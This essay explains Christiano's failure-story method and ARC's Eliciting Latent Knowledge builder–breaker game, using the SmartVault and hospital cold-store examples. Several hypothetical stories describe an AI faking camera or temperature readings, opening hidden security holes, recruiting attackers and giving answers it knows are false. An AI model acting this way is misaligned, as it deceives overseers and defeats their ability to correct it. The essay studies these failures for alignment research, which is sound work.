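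The argument depends on the third step. A team could in principle learn from a large dataset by splitting it in two, having each half of the team summarize one part, and then combining the summaries. Each half could divide its own share in the same way. If that worked, learning would happen inside the amplification tree, where helpers could inspect it. But the final conclusion would depend on the summaries, and Christiano thought these would be too large for the model to memorize and would take too much computation to recreate for each question. To work out what "qapla" means, for instance, a team would need a summary of how the word is used across the Klingon text, which would depend on similar summaries for the words around it. Gradient descent instead adjusts the estimated meanings of all the words together and keeps only the result.

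Yudkowsky had asked whether people who each work for a day could invent something new. The failure story can hold even if they could. It requires only that one kind of useful thinking, learning from a mass of weak evidence, takes little compute for gradient descent but an impractical amount of work for a team of helpers.

In 2020, Christiano did not find it very plausible that amplification or debate could be a scalable solution on its own, but he still considered amplification by far the best concrete strategy to develop further. When asked whether he had become more pessimistic about amplification, he answered that the post did not reflect any such change.

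### Rejecting algorithms by telling stories

By March 2021, Christiano was treating a story of this kind as enough to reject an algorithm. *My research methodology* describes how he alternates between thinking of a plausible alignment algorithm and thinking of a plausible story about how it fails. He rules the algorithm out if any such story ends in egregious misalignment, meaning that the AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He also rules it out if the story shows that it is uncompetitive with the unaligned benchmark. The story does not have to be likely, because he wants an algorithm that works in the worst case.

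This standard is much stricter than working in practice, and he conceded that it might be impossible to meet. But he thought the work could be easier in some ways. Thinking of one failure takes less time than predicting how an algorithm will usually behave, so he could go through many ideas quickly. He could also study simple, extreme cases, since an algorithm that works in the worst case has to handle those too, and he didn't need to know what future AI would look like.

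Christiano's work could end with a precise algorithm for which he cannot tell any failure story, and the next step would be to build it and see how it works. It could also end with the stories against particular algorithms combining into one hard case that seems to defeat every possible algorithm, which would at least show where the difficulty lies. Before giving up on alignment, he would examine the stories. He would discard any story that contradicted itself or something he knew about the world, and he might add an explicit assumption to rule out others like it.

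He put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story at 25 to 50 per cent. The estimate came largely from what he called "a soup of optimistic intuitions". One was that researchers surprisingly often either solve a problem in theoretical computer science or learn why they cannot. He thought worst-case alignment resembled those problems, though he acknowledged that it was far less precisely stated. Even if he succeeded, he expected only convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to break the algorithm, not a proof of safety. He also gave about a 50 per cent chance that no big theoretical insight was coming and that only experiments would matter.

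Christiano compared his method to the early days of modern cryptography, when researchers told stories about how someone might learn a secret and only gradually arrived at exact definitions. His own definition of failure was still informal, and people soon disputed how strange a story could be and still count as plausible. But he had reversed the burden of proof he had applied in 2018. He now considered a failure story "basically plausible until proven implausible", so the algorithm's defender had to find the contradiction.

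### From human feedback to imitative generalization

Christiano illustrated the method with three algorithms, each an attempt to fix the failure of the one before. The first is plain human feedback. An AI watches the world through cameras and learns to predict what they will show after any action it might take. People rate the predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and the AI searches for plans whose predicted videos this model rates highly. In the failure story, the AI understands the world better than its raters do. It finds a plan that gathers resources by means they cannot see, then uses those resources to make the cameras show a false scene that looks better than any real future.

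Christiano thought this was pretty likely to happen eventually, though possibly after a long time, but he did not claim to know that it would. To check that the story held together, he filled in more of it. For example, the AI might set some configuration files to open a security hole that no one understands, then send an innocent-looking email that recruits an outside attacker. If the developers had asked the AI to design a computing cluster, the attacker could corrupt the tests that measure the cluster's performance. He found no contradiction in the added detail, so he rejected the algorithm.

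Amplification gives the raters AI assistants, which can point out consequences of a plan that people would miss. In the story about inaccessible information, the raters might still miss the important consequences because the assistants cannot reconstruct what gradient descent found.

Imitative generalization, the next algorithm, changes what the training searches for. The developers no longer look for any model that predicts the data, however incomprehensible it is. They look for a description of the world that a human can understand, perhaps with help from AI assistants, and that enables the human to predict the data. With *z* for the description, and for each example an input *x* and an outcome *y*, the search maximizes

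log prior(*z*) + Σ log P_H(*y* | *x*, *z*).

The first term measures how plausible the description looks before anyone has seen the data. The second measures how well a human predicts what happens after reading the description.

In the Klingon case, Christiano suggested training a helper model that explains phrases, a scheme he called a vague hope. A human reads part of a Klingon text with the helper's explanations and guesses the next word, and training adjusts the helper to improve those guesses. The human can then use the same helper to judge English translations. One commenter noticed that the helper could give hints about the next word instead of explaining the text. If the next word is Klingon for "pineapple", its explanation could be that the text is about a spiky fruit that goes on pizza. The human would guess correctly without learning what the text means. Only the prior can penalize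 such explanations, and Christiano had already written that nobody had a credible way to represent a prior over complex programs.

### The simulation that could not run

Christiano's story against imitative generalization again uses the example of the room with Alice and Bob. Suppose that the AI learns to model the world at the level of atoms, and predicts what people will do by simulating the atoms they consist of. Suppose also that it can easily read the training data directly off the simulation, perhaps by locating the atoms of the computer that stores it. Any description that allows a human to predict the data must then include all the facts about atoms. Explaining which atoms make up Alice, and what she is doing, would make the description longer and so lower its prior. It would not improve the predictions, which are already as good as the facts about atoms can make them. The search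 therefore leaves the explanation out, and the human can predict every pixel without knowing whether someone has hacked the camera.

In 2019 Christiano had hoped that a bridge between atoms and people would be worth including because it would explain facts that nothing else explained. The data in this story contain no such facts, so including the bridge has only a downside. The danger comes when the AI makes plans with its low-level model and the overseers have to judge them without the bridge, which leaves them in the same position as the raters in the first story. The story itself does not describe an AI deceiving anyone.

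The story turned out to be inconsistent, because the computer running the simulation is part of the world it simulates, and no computer can run a detailed physical simulation of a world that includes itself. This was a valid defence under Christiano's rules, and it gave him what he called "a temporary sigh of relief".

Christiano repaired the story by making the simulation less complete. An AI has to reason about some parts of the world at a high level, but it could still use concepts that are lower-level than the ones people know, or simpler ones that are merely alien. It could make predictions without translating those concepts into human terms, so the search would still not need to include a translation. Christiano acknowledged that more detail might expose another contradiction. He had thought about the story enough to believe that something like it could really happen, and he went back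 to improving or replacing the algorithm.

He admitted that the story was exotic, and said he had included it partly to show how broadly he was willing to interpret "plausible". The episode is some evidence that the method can help its user catch errors, since he found and acknowledged a fatal flaw in his own story. But proving one version of a story impossible does not protect the algorithm if the story's author can keep the mechanism and change the setting, much as defenders of amplification could replace a criticized component.

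### An old objection and a new verdict

Rohin Shah, whose newsletter had covered the 2018 exchange, approved of the general method but was puzzled by its history. As he remembered it, several people, probably including Christiano, had said early on that translation looked like a hard case for amplification. He thought *Inaccessible information* stated the same objection more clearly and generally. He asked what had changed to make the objection count as a failure story and lead Christiano to look for a different algorithm.

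Christiano's answer was that less had changed than it seemed. He did not think there had ever been a time when he couldn't tell a story about how amplification might fail. He was perhaps most optimistic while writing a post about an early version called ALBA, and by the time he finished it he basically had a failure story for that version. His view of how much the scheme would have to change had shifted, and he saw no clear line between a big change to an algorithm and a new algorithm.

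In 2016 Christiano thought that the learning itself might take place inside the amplification tree, and that the main problem would be keeping it aligned there. Around the same time he began to think that amplification could at best supply an enlightened prior, a well-considered starting point that the system would then update on evidence. Until mid-2017 he still found it plausible that something like amplification would work without too many big changes, but by early 2018 he thought it needed more fundamental extra ingredients. Yudkowsky wrote down his objections that March, so by this account Christiano was defending amplification in public at about the time he had concluded it was incomplete. These positions are compatible, since he told Yudkowsky that no one claimed to have finished, but readers could not have learned from the exchange which gap worried him.

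Much of the delay had to do with Christiano's job. He had largely stopped doing theory in 2016 to help start applied work, and he eventually ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, as Filan mentions when introducing him. He told Shah that he was returning to theory for a variety of reasons, but definitely not because he had recently come to believe the algorithms weren't ready. His recent posts were mostly an attempt to bring his public writing up to date with what he already thought. Wei Dai noticed that Christiano had denied any new pessimism only a month before publishing imitative generalization, and asked why. Christiano replied that *Inaccessible information* covered the same kinds of hard cases as his post from a year and a half earlier, and that he had meant it to clarify them.

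*Towards formalizing universality* supports him on this point, since it contains both the search for a program and the simulated room. Shah had only his recollection to go on for his views in 2016 and 2017, but nothing in it suggests that the 2021 method changed his mind about amplification. The method seems instead to have supplied a rule that turned an opinion he had held for about three years into a verdict.

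An informal version of the method may have helped Christiano form that opinion. He told Shah that in 2016 and 2017 he did not clearly understand what an overseer had to know for a system to be safe in the worst case, and had to work through a great many examples before he felt confident. Working through examples this way is close to telling failure stories, though he did not yet have a rule for when to stop.

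Even in 2021 he did not consider it obvious that learning inside the tree could not work, and he did not think anyone had written up very clean arguments against it. His second reason for doubt was that very large trees of argument might hide errors that no debater could find. He also kept much of amplification, since imitative generalization may need amplified assistants to help people understand the descriptions it finds.

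So far Christiano had proposed the algorithms, told the failure stories and judged them himself. He had discussed the problem with colleagues at OpenAI, mostly Geoffrey Irving, his co-author on debate. He recalled that Irving was never as worried about it as he was, partly because Irving wanted a method good enough to work in practice and did not require it to work in the worst case.

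## What counted as a valid counterexample

In December 2021, ARC published *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which split this work between a builder, who proposes algorithms, and a breaker, who describes how they might fail. The report sets out the steps of a round and what the breaker has to show to win.

The game concerns eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of training a model to report what it knows about events that its overseers cannot see. Christiano's failure story against amplification had depended on such events. The ELK set-up keeps the predictor of camera footage from his earlier examples and adds a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions in ordinary language. If the reporter answers honestly, the overseers can reject any plan that works by fooling the sensors.

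### The five steps of a round

A round runs as follows. The examples come from the report's simplest strategy, which is for an AI that guards a diamond in a vault.

1. The builder proposes a training strategy. Here, the developers train the reporter only on questions that people can answer with confidence, and hope that it will also answer harder ones honestly.
2. The breaker proposes a test case, an imagined world in which the strategy might fail. Here, the predictor and the humans both reason with Bayes nets (networks of variables linked by probabilities), but their nets contain different variables.
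3. The builder describes the reporter that the strategy should produce in that world. This is the direct translator, which takes what the predictor has worked out and restates it in human terms.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the training might produce instead. This is the human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer.
5. The builder may argue that the case is implausible. The builder can ask the breaker for more detail and then look for contradictions, or argue that the training would find the good reporter after all.

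If the builder wins the argument in the last step, the breaker looks for a new case against the same strategy. If the breaker wins, the builder needs a new strategy. The game can end with a strategy ready for experiments or with a case that defeats every strategy the players can think of. Christiano had already described these two endings for his own method.

The third step, in which the builder describes an honest reporter for the breaker's world, has no counterpart in the encryption game. Without it, a breaker could win by inventing a world in which no reporter could answer well. Once the builder has described an honest reporter, the training strategy is at fault if it doesn't produce that reporter.

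A commenter on *My research methodology* recognized the same logic in "counterexample-guided" techniques from research on programming languages. Write *x* for a strategy, *y* for a plausible world, and P(*x*, *y*) for the claim that *x* is safe in *y*. The researchers want to establish

∃*x* ∀*y* P(*x*, *y*),

which means that some strategy is safe in every plausible world. It is hard to search for such a strategy directly, because each candidate needs checking against all the worlds. The technique instead starts with any *x* and an empty list of worlds. It looks for one world in which *x* fails, adds that world to the list, finds a new *x* that is safe in every world on the list, and repeats. Because the list is short, each search has to deal with only one of the two quantifiers.

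The loop ends when no world is left in which *x* fails. For a precisely stated problem, a computer can sometimes prove that no such world exists, but ARC's breaker can only fail to think of one. Another commenter pointed out that failing to think of a bad world doesn't mean there are none. Christiano replied that the difference would not matter until they had an algorithm for which they could think of no failure story, which felt a long way off. They would then look for a reason why no such story could exist.

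The loop also needs a test for whether P is false and a rule for which worlds count. The ELK report defines the test fairly exactly, but it relies mostly on the word "plausible" to determine which worlds count.

### What the breaker has to show

To win, the breaker has to argue that the reporter gave a clearly bad answer "despite knowing better". This requires three claims:

- The model understands the question. It is enough if the model can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean.
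- Its answer is unambiguously wrong. The question will usually be about something concrete that people easily understand, such as whether the diamond is in the room, and the situation must be a central example of its kind.
- It knows that its answer is wrong. This is most likely when the model correctly predicts the observable effects of an event while claiming that the event did not happen.

These conditions avoid the problem of inferring beliefs from a computation, which Christiano had faced in 2019. The breaker needs only one case where it would be hard to deny that the model knows.

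The third condition also excludes cases where the predictor itself is mistaken. If a thief's trick causes the predictor to wrongly predict that the diamond is safe, the reporter will give the wrong answer, but so would a direct translator, so the breaker can't use the case as a counterexample.

Christiano and colleagues call this the "narrow" version of the problem and argue that solving it may be enough to deploy AI safely. They thought they might one day have a strategy whose remaining errors were all debatable, so that an observer would never say the model had definitely failed, and they would have considered such a strategy very promising.

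The builder's solution must also use only a little more computation than training the unaligned benchmark, so a strategy that would expose every bad reporter but needs a hundred times as much computation does not qualify. The report does not quantify "a little". In his methodology post, Christiano had written that it really matters whether an aligned system costs 1.01 or 101 times as much, and that experiments would have to measure this.

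### What the breaker may leave out

The breaker can use any case that is neither logically inconsistent nor physically impossible, without having to show that it is likely. The strategy is "not allowed to fail" in any such case. Christiano and his co-authors feared that a method that worked for human-level AI might fail soon after AI passed that level, with little warning and too little time to develop another. They wanted a method that would work no matter how large the models became or what the models learned.

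The model in the test case doesn't have to be realistic either. Christiano and his co-authors expected real models to mix heuristics, deduction and methods nobody has thought of, yet their predictor reasons with a single Bayes net. They thought a messy model would probably still do some of its reasoning in a similar way, and they had found similar counterexamples in other simple test cases. In the methodology post, Christiano added that he had seen no alignment scheme that works because a model is complex. A bigger, messier model is more likely to have some neurons that people can easily understand, but less likely to be understandable in every part. He allowed builders one objection to simple models, that a story is implausible if it needs the model to be too weak, for example unable to speak a natural language.

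Most importantly, the breaker does not have to prove that the training will go wrong. If the humans make no mistakes in their labels, the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answer to every training question and receive the same score. It is not obvious which of them gradient descent would find, and this uncertainty is enough for the breaker to win.

*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* gives a reason to question this rule. It argues that people confuse several grounds for assuming the worst. When an opponent is searching for a flaw, it hardly matters how rare the flaw is, because the opponent will probably find it. But gradient descent is not an opponent, so it matters how common the bad models are. If half the models it could find were aligned, developers would have a 50 per cent chance of getting an aligned one. By this reasoning, the possibility of a human simulator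 is little reason to predict that training will produce one.

The same post describes a better justification for ARC's rule. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message. They know this is usually false, but a method that is secure under that assumption will also work in any easier situation. ARC's breaker can use unlikely cases for the same purpose. A break then shows that the builder's strategy is not a general solution, but it doesn't show how often the strategy would fail in practice.

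Finally, the breaker may leave most of a counterexample's details vague. In ARC's research, the breaker usually begins by attacking a whole category of strategies. If that is difficult, the builder fills in more details to make the breaker's job easier. Christiano and his co-authors compare a vague counterexample to an informal proof, which mathematicians accept because they expect somebody could write it out formally. If nobody can make a vague counterexample more precise, Christiano and his co-authors take this as a sign that they have trusted their intuitions too far.

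Christiano had earlier compared his stories to the hard cases of computer science, such as a graph made of two dense clusters with only two edges between them. He accepted that a theorist's sense of what counts as a hard case is better grounded, because a theorist can list every point and edge of a graph, while nobody can fully specify a world. But he considered this mostly a difference of degree, since theorists rarely need to write out the whole graph.

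Many failure stories involve a plan that people cannot understand, so the breaker cannot describe it. A commenter on the methodology post got around this by making everyone less intelligent. In his version, very dumb goblins build an AI as smart as an average human and reward it for assembling furniture. The goblins lose track of objects they cannot see, so the AI turns off its cameras, drags in more furniture from the office next door and collects the reward. A human reader can follow the whole trick and see why the goblins could not. This makes the original story easier to check for contradictions, though it is not evidence that people will ever be in the goblins' position.

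### Three cases under the rules

For example, suppose a hospital uses an AI to run its vaccine cold store, which must stay below 8 °C. The predictor forecasts what the temperature display will show. The staff have trained the reporter only on days when they were sure what had happened.

In the first case, the AI finds that it can save electricity by switching off the cooling and feeding the display an old recording. The display reads 4 °C all week while the vaccines warm to 25 °C, which is clearly too warm for them. The staff ask whether the vaccines are still cold, and the reporter answers yes. The model understands the question, since it can predict how the staff would answer any question about what "cold" means. It also correctly forecasts the steady 4 °C reading, which it could hardly do with the cooling off unless it had taken the recording into account. The reporter answers as the staff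 would after reading the display. Training could produce such a reporter because the staff were right on every training day, so it made no mistakes. The case is a clear counterexample even if no hospital ever has such an AI.

Now suppose that the cooling works, but somebody leaves the door open and the vaccines spend a minute at 8.3 °C. The reporter answers that the vaccines have stayed cold. Pharmacists might differ on whether this is true, depending on how strict they are, so the answer is not unambiguously wrong and the breaker loses. The breaker could instead ask whether the temperature went above 8 °C, which has a definite answer. But the breaker would then have to show that the predictor tracks the temperature closely enough to determine that answer.

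In the third case, the breaker describes a reporter that always answers yes when the staff ask whether the vaccines are cold, and claims that it made no mistakes in training. When the builder asks what the training data contain, the breaker agrees that they include days when the cooling plainly failed, which the staff labelled "no". The reporter must have got those days wrong, so the case contradicts itself and the builder wins. The breaker can return with a reporter that answers yes whenever the display reads 4 °C, which is the first case again. Christiano's story about a computer that simulates its own world also contained a real contradiction, which a repair then removed while keeping the mechanism.

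### Shah's story against every algorithm

These cases were easy to judge because they involve ordinary events. Rohin Shah had already found a much harder one in the comments on the methodology post. His basic worry about AI is that developers cannot fully control which patterns of thought an algorithm learns, or how those patterns behave in new circumstances. It seemed to him that he could give this answer every time it was his turn to find a failure. Christiano replied that it was not yet a story, because a story has to end with something bad happening. Shah then supplied one:

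1. Developers train an agent that can take many kinds of action, so they can't make it safe just by restricting what it is able to do.
2. There is some plausible circumstance that they did not consider. This holds even if they have amplified help, because amplified humans still have limits.
3. Whatever constraints they place on the agent's thinking, they have not tested them in that circumstance.
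4. The agent has learned a rule that works in every circumstance they did consider, but fails in this one. To exclude this, they would need a proof that the rule cannot misfire whatever happens, and Shah thought such a proof was close to impossible.
5. The circumstance occurs, the rule misfires, and the agent does something unsafe.

The story does not depend on which algorithm the developers used, so if it counts as a break, it defeats every algorithm and no builder can ever win. Shah did not claim that the story was probable, but Christiano's method did not require that. Shah also could not say what the overlooked circumstance was, since amplified humans could presumably think of anything he could. He still thought the story met Christiano's standard, which is that there must be some way to fill in the remaining details consistently with everything one knows about the world. He compared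 the situation to a person being teleported to a universe with different physics, where their human abilities would not help and they would die immediately.

Christiano answered that he basically starts there. He then asks what about the rule and the circumstance leads the AI to kill people. He usually begins by saying what kind of model the training produced, which has to behave well in training and could plausibly kill people elsewhere. He then tests his own story by looking for a different model that does even better in training or is easier to learn. If the added details contradict each other, he backtracks. If he becomes fairly convinced that the rest could be filled in, he accepts the story and looks for a new algorithm or a new assumption.

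The first vaccine case would survive this questioning because it specifies the rule (answer from the display), the circumstance (the display shows a recording) and why the two together produce a false answer. Shah's version has only placeholders for all three.

Christiano may press for detail on any point, but only a bounded number of times before he has to admit that the story seems plausible enough. He described two extremes that this avoids. One is to accept "the algorithm fails and then it turns out you die", which is certainly plausible. The other is to insist on more detail until the story specifies the entire model, which might have a billion parameters. He agreed that his approach involves discretion.

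Shah replied that this was the part he could not yet replicate. He did not think he and Christiano disagreed, and he meant the remark more as a statement about his own abilities than as a judgment of the method. But if someone who had followed Christiano's work for years could not tell which stories count, two competent players could reach opposite verdicts on the same case without either breaking a rule.

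The ELK report, published later that year, partly addresses the problem. A breaker must now describe a particular bad reporter, and its answer must meet the three conditions, so Shah's placeholders would not be enough. But the report does not specify how many times the builder may ask for more detail. This matters because the cryptographers' reason for assuming the worst applies only while the problem remains soluble. If the game allowed Shah's story, the builder could not win, and the results could no longer be used to distinguish one strategy from another.

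Christiano also lets himself rule out a group of stories by making an explicit assumption about the world. One commenter, who had designed an agent with safety mechanisms, asked how far this goes. He wanted to assume a very low risk of one error, in which the agent destroys those mechanisms while its predictor wrongly shows them intact. He admitted that one can always construct a highly unlikely story in which his design fails. If builders may assume such stories away because they are improbable, then likelihood again affects whether a counterexample counts.

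### Five levels of caution

Another commenter asked Christiano directly what "plausible" meant. The question came with a scale of five attitudes to alignment, which differ in what it takes to satisfy the people who hold them:

| Level | What satisfies them |
|---|---|
| Naive alignment | They can tell a story about how the scheme works. |
| Typical-case alignment | They have tried hard to think of failures, and failure does not seem the most likely outcome. |
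| Worst-case alignment | They have tried hard and cannot think of a plausible failure. |
| Ordinary paranoia | They have tried hard and cannot think of a logically and physically possible failure. |
| Security mindset | They can also write out an argument that the scheme will not fail, from concrete premises that each seem highly likely to be true. |

The commenter expected to find naive alignment at many AI companies and the typical-case attitude at the better ones, and thought MIRI advocated the security mindset. Christiano's method seemed to belong at the worst-case level. But the method would amount to ordinary paranoia if he used "plausible" loosely, and would be close to typical-case alignment if he used the word strictly.

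Christiano did not consider worst-case alignment and ordinary paranoia very different. He described plausibility as a spectrum and saw no need to draw a firm line. He was content for the most plausible remaining failure to become less plausible over time, until it was obviously completely implausible. He regarded the security mindset as a more distant stopping point for the same method. After trying for a while to find a failure story, researchers could start writing an argument that none could exist, though he expected experiments to replace much of the theory by then.

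This answer is reasonable for someone deciding what to work on next, because the first failures that come to mind are usually not borderline cases. It helps less when two people disagree about a strange case. The ELK report's wording is stricter than its frequent use of "plausible" suggests. The report defends its Bayes-net case by arguing that the case is neither logically inconsistent nor physically impossible, which is almost exactly the commenter's definition of ordinary paranoia.

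### The 2018 dispute under these rules

The rules settle several questions that Yudkowsky and Christiano had left open in 2018.

| Question | 2018 exchange | ELK rules |
|---|---|---|
| What does the critic attack? | A family of methods with replaceable parts | A strategy, or a category of strategies, that the builder has proposed |
| What counts as failure? | No agreed definition | A false answer that meets three conditions |
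| Do unlikely cases count? | Not agreed | Yes, unless they are inconsistent or impossible |
| Who has the burden of proof? | Each man placed it on the other | The breaker describes a case, and the builder must then refute it |
| What follows a successful attack? | The defender could switch to a vaguer component | The builder concedes the round and proposes a new strategy |
| Who judges? | Nobody | Nobody independent |

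Under the ELK rules, the breaker may attack every version of a vague idea at once, and the builder has to add detail if the breaker finds this difficult. This change in how the game treats vagueness would have greatly affected replies such as informed oversight.

Only some of Yudkowsky's objections would now count as breaks. His Rubik's Cube program meets all three conditions if the developers ask whether it transmits anything and the reporter says no, even though the model predicts the phone signals. His Chinese Room Bureaucracy does not meet them, because he described no particular false answer. He also asked whether people who each work for one day could invent a new algorithm. That question is about what amplification can do, so it would matter only if a builder's strategy relied on such a team. ARC had defined failure for a model that answers questions about the world, a much narrower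 subject than the one the two men had argued about.

The players still had to judge how strange a case may be, how much detail is enough, and how much extra computation a strategy may use. In the encryption game, by contrast, the challenger's coin determines who was right. Christiano and colleagues write that they very rarely need full precision "to feel like we know who is going to win the game". This works when the builder and the breaker are colleagues with similar intuitions. But a builder with different intuitions could keep asking for more detail in the fifth step, and there is no rule for when the breaker may refuse.

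## How amplification fared in the game, round by round

Amplification is the third strategy that the builder tries in the ELK report. Christiano and his co-authors assume that it produces honest AI helpers, which is most of what its critics had doubted, but they reject it anyway because the helpers might require too many resources. Each strategy is a response to the counterexample that defeated the previous one, so understanding amplification requires understanding the first two rounds.

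### The SmartVault

All the rounds take place in the SmartVault, an imaginary building that holds a diamond. The vault has so many sensors and moving parts that its owner cannot work out how to use them against a clever thief, so an AI operates them. As in Christiano's earlier example of plain human feedback, the AI looks for the actions whose predicted video people would rate most highly.

People can judge a video even when they cannot follow the actions that led to it. But a video of a safe diamond may come from a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), an essay that explains the report to general readers, gives a simpler case in which a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. If people reward the AI for such a video, they train it to let thieves do this, even if it could easily have stopped them. The owner could install more cameras,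 but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on that, because a sufficiently elaborate plan might fool every camera. The owner would then have to keep adding sensors to guard against his own security system.

They rely on the reporter instead. It shares the part of the predictor that infers what is happening, so an honest reporter could tell the owner that the diamond had left its pedestal, even if he could not understand how the theft worked.

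### Two reporters with the same score

In the breaker's test case, the predictor and the people each reason with a Bayes net, whose variables are called nodes. The predictor fills in the nodes for the first part of the video and for the AI's actions. It then calculates how probable each combination of values is for the remaining nodes, and uses the result to predict the second part of the video. People do the same, but their net has different nodes. If the camera will show a diamond only because a robber has tampered with the camera, the predictor's intermediate nodes must somehow reflect the tampering.

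The direct translator converts the predictor's nodes into human ones. For example, the predictor might have a node for every point in space, recording what is there. People might have a single node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "out of the country". The translator goes through the points until it finds the diamond, then checks which human value fits.

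The human simulator ignores the nodes in between. It answers as a person would after seeing only the actions and the two parts of the video.

The following figures are invented for illustration. The staff label 10,000 clips by answering whether the diamond is in the room:

| Clips | Number | Staff's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | 9,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
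| A thief takes it in plain view | 990 | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a taped-up photograph, and the staff don't notice | 10 | Yes | No | Yes |

On the first 9,990 clips, both reporters agree with every label. Their loss, which here is the share of answers that differ from the labels, is zero, so the data give no reason to prefer either. The staff mislabelled the last ten clips, in which the diamond is gone. The predictor has detected this, so the translator truthfully answers no, and the training counts ten errors against it, a loss of 0.1 per cent over all the clips. The simulator repeats the staff's mistake, so its loss stays at zero. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* points out that after a single wrong label, the only rule that fits all the data is "tell what the human questioner thinks is the truth".

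Christiano and colleagues set such errors aside, although they count Yudkowsky among the writers who see them as the core obstacle, at least for sufficiently powerful AI. Developers could penalize an answer only when people are confident that another is clearly better, train an AI critic to point out possible mistakes in labels, and recheck the few clips that have an unusually large influence on the reporter. Christiano and colleagues thought even an error rate of one in a billion might be achievable.

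They also thought that a method that favoured the translator on perfect data would tolerate some mistakes. Suppose that training penalized some feature of the simulator as heavily as four wrong answers. The translator would then win with three wrong labels but lose with ten. The number of errors a method can tolerate depends on how strongly it favours the translator, so Christiano and colleagues wanted to find something that favours it at all before they worried about errors. In the rounds that follow, the breaker has to win with every label correct.

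### Easy questions, then a human operator

The opening strategy, training only on easy questions, fails even if a weak AI runs the vault during training and any tampering is obvious. Every label is still a person's judgment of a video and a set of actions, and the human simulator reproduces those judgments.

The builder therefore looks for labels from someone who knows more than the observer. A trusted person operates the vault by hand, tries to fool the people watching, and labels the clips herself. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could find by looking. The operator finds flaws 7, 9 and 42 and bases her plan on flaw 9. An observer who finds flaws 12, 17 and 90 sees no sign that anyone has used them and concludes that the diamond is safe. The operator labels the clip as a theft. A reporter that simulates the observer gets this clip wrong, while the direct translator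 gets it right if the predictor has detected the flaw.

The breaker answers with a simulator that still reasons with the human Bayes net, but as thoroughly as it can. It checks all hundred flaws and finds that the operator has used number 9. It will miss some tricks, because perfect reasoning of this kind would take an impractical amount of computation. In the breaker's case, however, it misses a trick only when the predictor has missed it too. The translator also answers wrongly then, so no clip in the training data favours it over the simulator any more.

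The two reporters give different answers once a superhuman AI runs the vault. The AI finds a way to corrupt the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless, using a fact about transistors that no human knows. The human net has no node for this fact, so the diligent simulator reports that the diamond is safe, while the translator would report that it is gone.

### Amplification as a source of labels

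The operator could not label such an attack because nobody understood it, so the builder's next strategy is to improve human understanding. People already learn about the world by reading, arguing and running experiments, which Christiano and colleagues call "doing science". If AI learns very quickly, people may not keep up by doing science unaided, so AI helpers have to do much of it. Amplification enters the game here as a way to train those helpers safely, along with debate and recursive reward modeling, a related scheme that also divides a task until people can judge the smallest parts directly.

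If the helpers discover the fact about transistors and explain it to the operator, she can use it to corrupt the camera herself and then label the clip correctly. The diligent simulator relies only on what people knew before the helpers arrived, so it mislabels the clip.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no viable way to train such helpers safely. For this round they assume there is, and that the helpers do science and honestly describe the results as well as their abilities, time and resources allow. They leave the training procedure vague because they think the same counterexample defeats every version of it. Christiano had spent some time on the obstacles to amplification and debate themselves, and had come to think the most severe difficulties were the ones that remain even in this optimistic case.

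The breaker's counterexample is that gradient descent may be more efficient than science. Gradient descent found the predictor's Bayes net because it explained the training data well. The helpers improve the human net by making changes that people understand. There is no obvious reason these two processes should need the same amount of computation to acquire the same knowledge, and either could need less for any particular kind of knowledge. Helpers able to teach people everything the SmartVault AI knows could therefore plausibly take far more computation to train than the SmartVault AI did.

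Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes proteins fold into. They think a model that could also break down and explain why a protein folds as it does might well cost significantly more to train than a more powerful successor to AlphaFold. They imagine a future in which the best way to predict biological systems is to train large networks on data, and people understand little about them except that they work.

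The rules allow the builder only slightly more computation than the unaligned benchmark needs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that training the predictor takes 100 units of computation and that it uses 100 facts that people did not know. The builder may use another 10 units, which is enough for the helpers to discover and explain 60 of those facts. Doing so for all 100 would take 1,000 units. The breaker describes a reporter that reasons as well as possible from the improved human net, including the 60 new facts. It answers every training question correctly, as far as the people and their helpers can tell. If the AI later tampers with the camera by a method that depends on one of the other 40 facts, this reporter will say that the diamond is safe.

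### What a defender of amplification could deny

The central premise is that gradient descent can find some useful knowledge with far fewer resources than people with honest helpers would need. The breaker does not need the stronger premise that some knowledge is beyond human understanding, however large the budget. In the example, people could learn all 100 facts with a budget of 1,000 units, and amplification would still lose the round.

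A defender could deny the premise about resources by showing how helpers can match gradient descent using a similar amount, perhaps by doing the learning inside the amplification tree. Christiano had doubted that this was possible but considered the question open. In a footnote, he and his co-authors accept as a valid defence any good argument that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can. But they could not see how the builder would make such an argument, or catch a breaker in a contradiction if the breaker "simply said 'no'" to each suggested way of learning a given fact.

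That footnote exposes a weakness in the breaker's case. In the round with the human operator, the breaker identified at least the kind of fact people were missing. Here, a complete case would describe a piece of knowledge and show that gradient descent finds it efficiently and that the helpers have no efficient way to find it. The last part would be very hard to prove because it covers every possible method. The builder would have to prove the opposite, that the helpers have an efficient way to find everything gradient descent can learn. Neither side has a proof, and the breaker wins the round under the rules because its case is plausible until somebody refutes it.

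The examples that are easiest to describe also favour the builder. A predictor that models atoms, while people think about solid objects, clearly has information they lack. But Christiano and colleagues do not consider so deep a difference in physics very likely. If it did occur, they would expect science to have an unusually good chance of outcompeting gradient descent, because scientists could trace how the new structures give rise to the familiar ones. The premise that science takes more computation than gradient descent is more credible for knowledge made up of very many weak regularities, such as what a language model has learned about a word's meaning. Such knowledge is hard to write down, and therefore hard to use in a detailed counterexample.

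The limit on spending is also open to challenge. Someone who thought governments could stop developers from using cheaper, riskier systems might accept a tenfold increase in cost, and with 1,000 units to spend, the helpers in the example would leave nothing unexplained. The defender could also drop the opaque predictor and let an amplified AI run the vault, using only what the helpers understand. That AI would know nothing about the diamond's location that the helpers didn't, but it might protect the diamond less well than a rival's system. Neither reply achieves what Christiano and colleagues wanted, which was a method that would remove the economic incentive to take risks even if incomprehensible AI turned out to be extremely useful.

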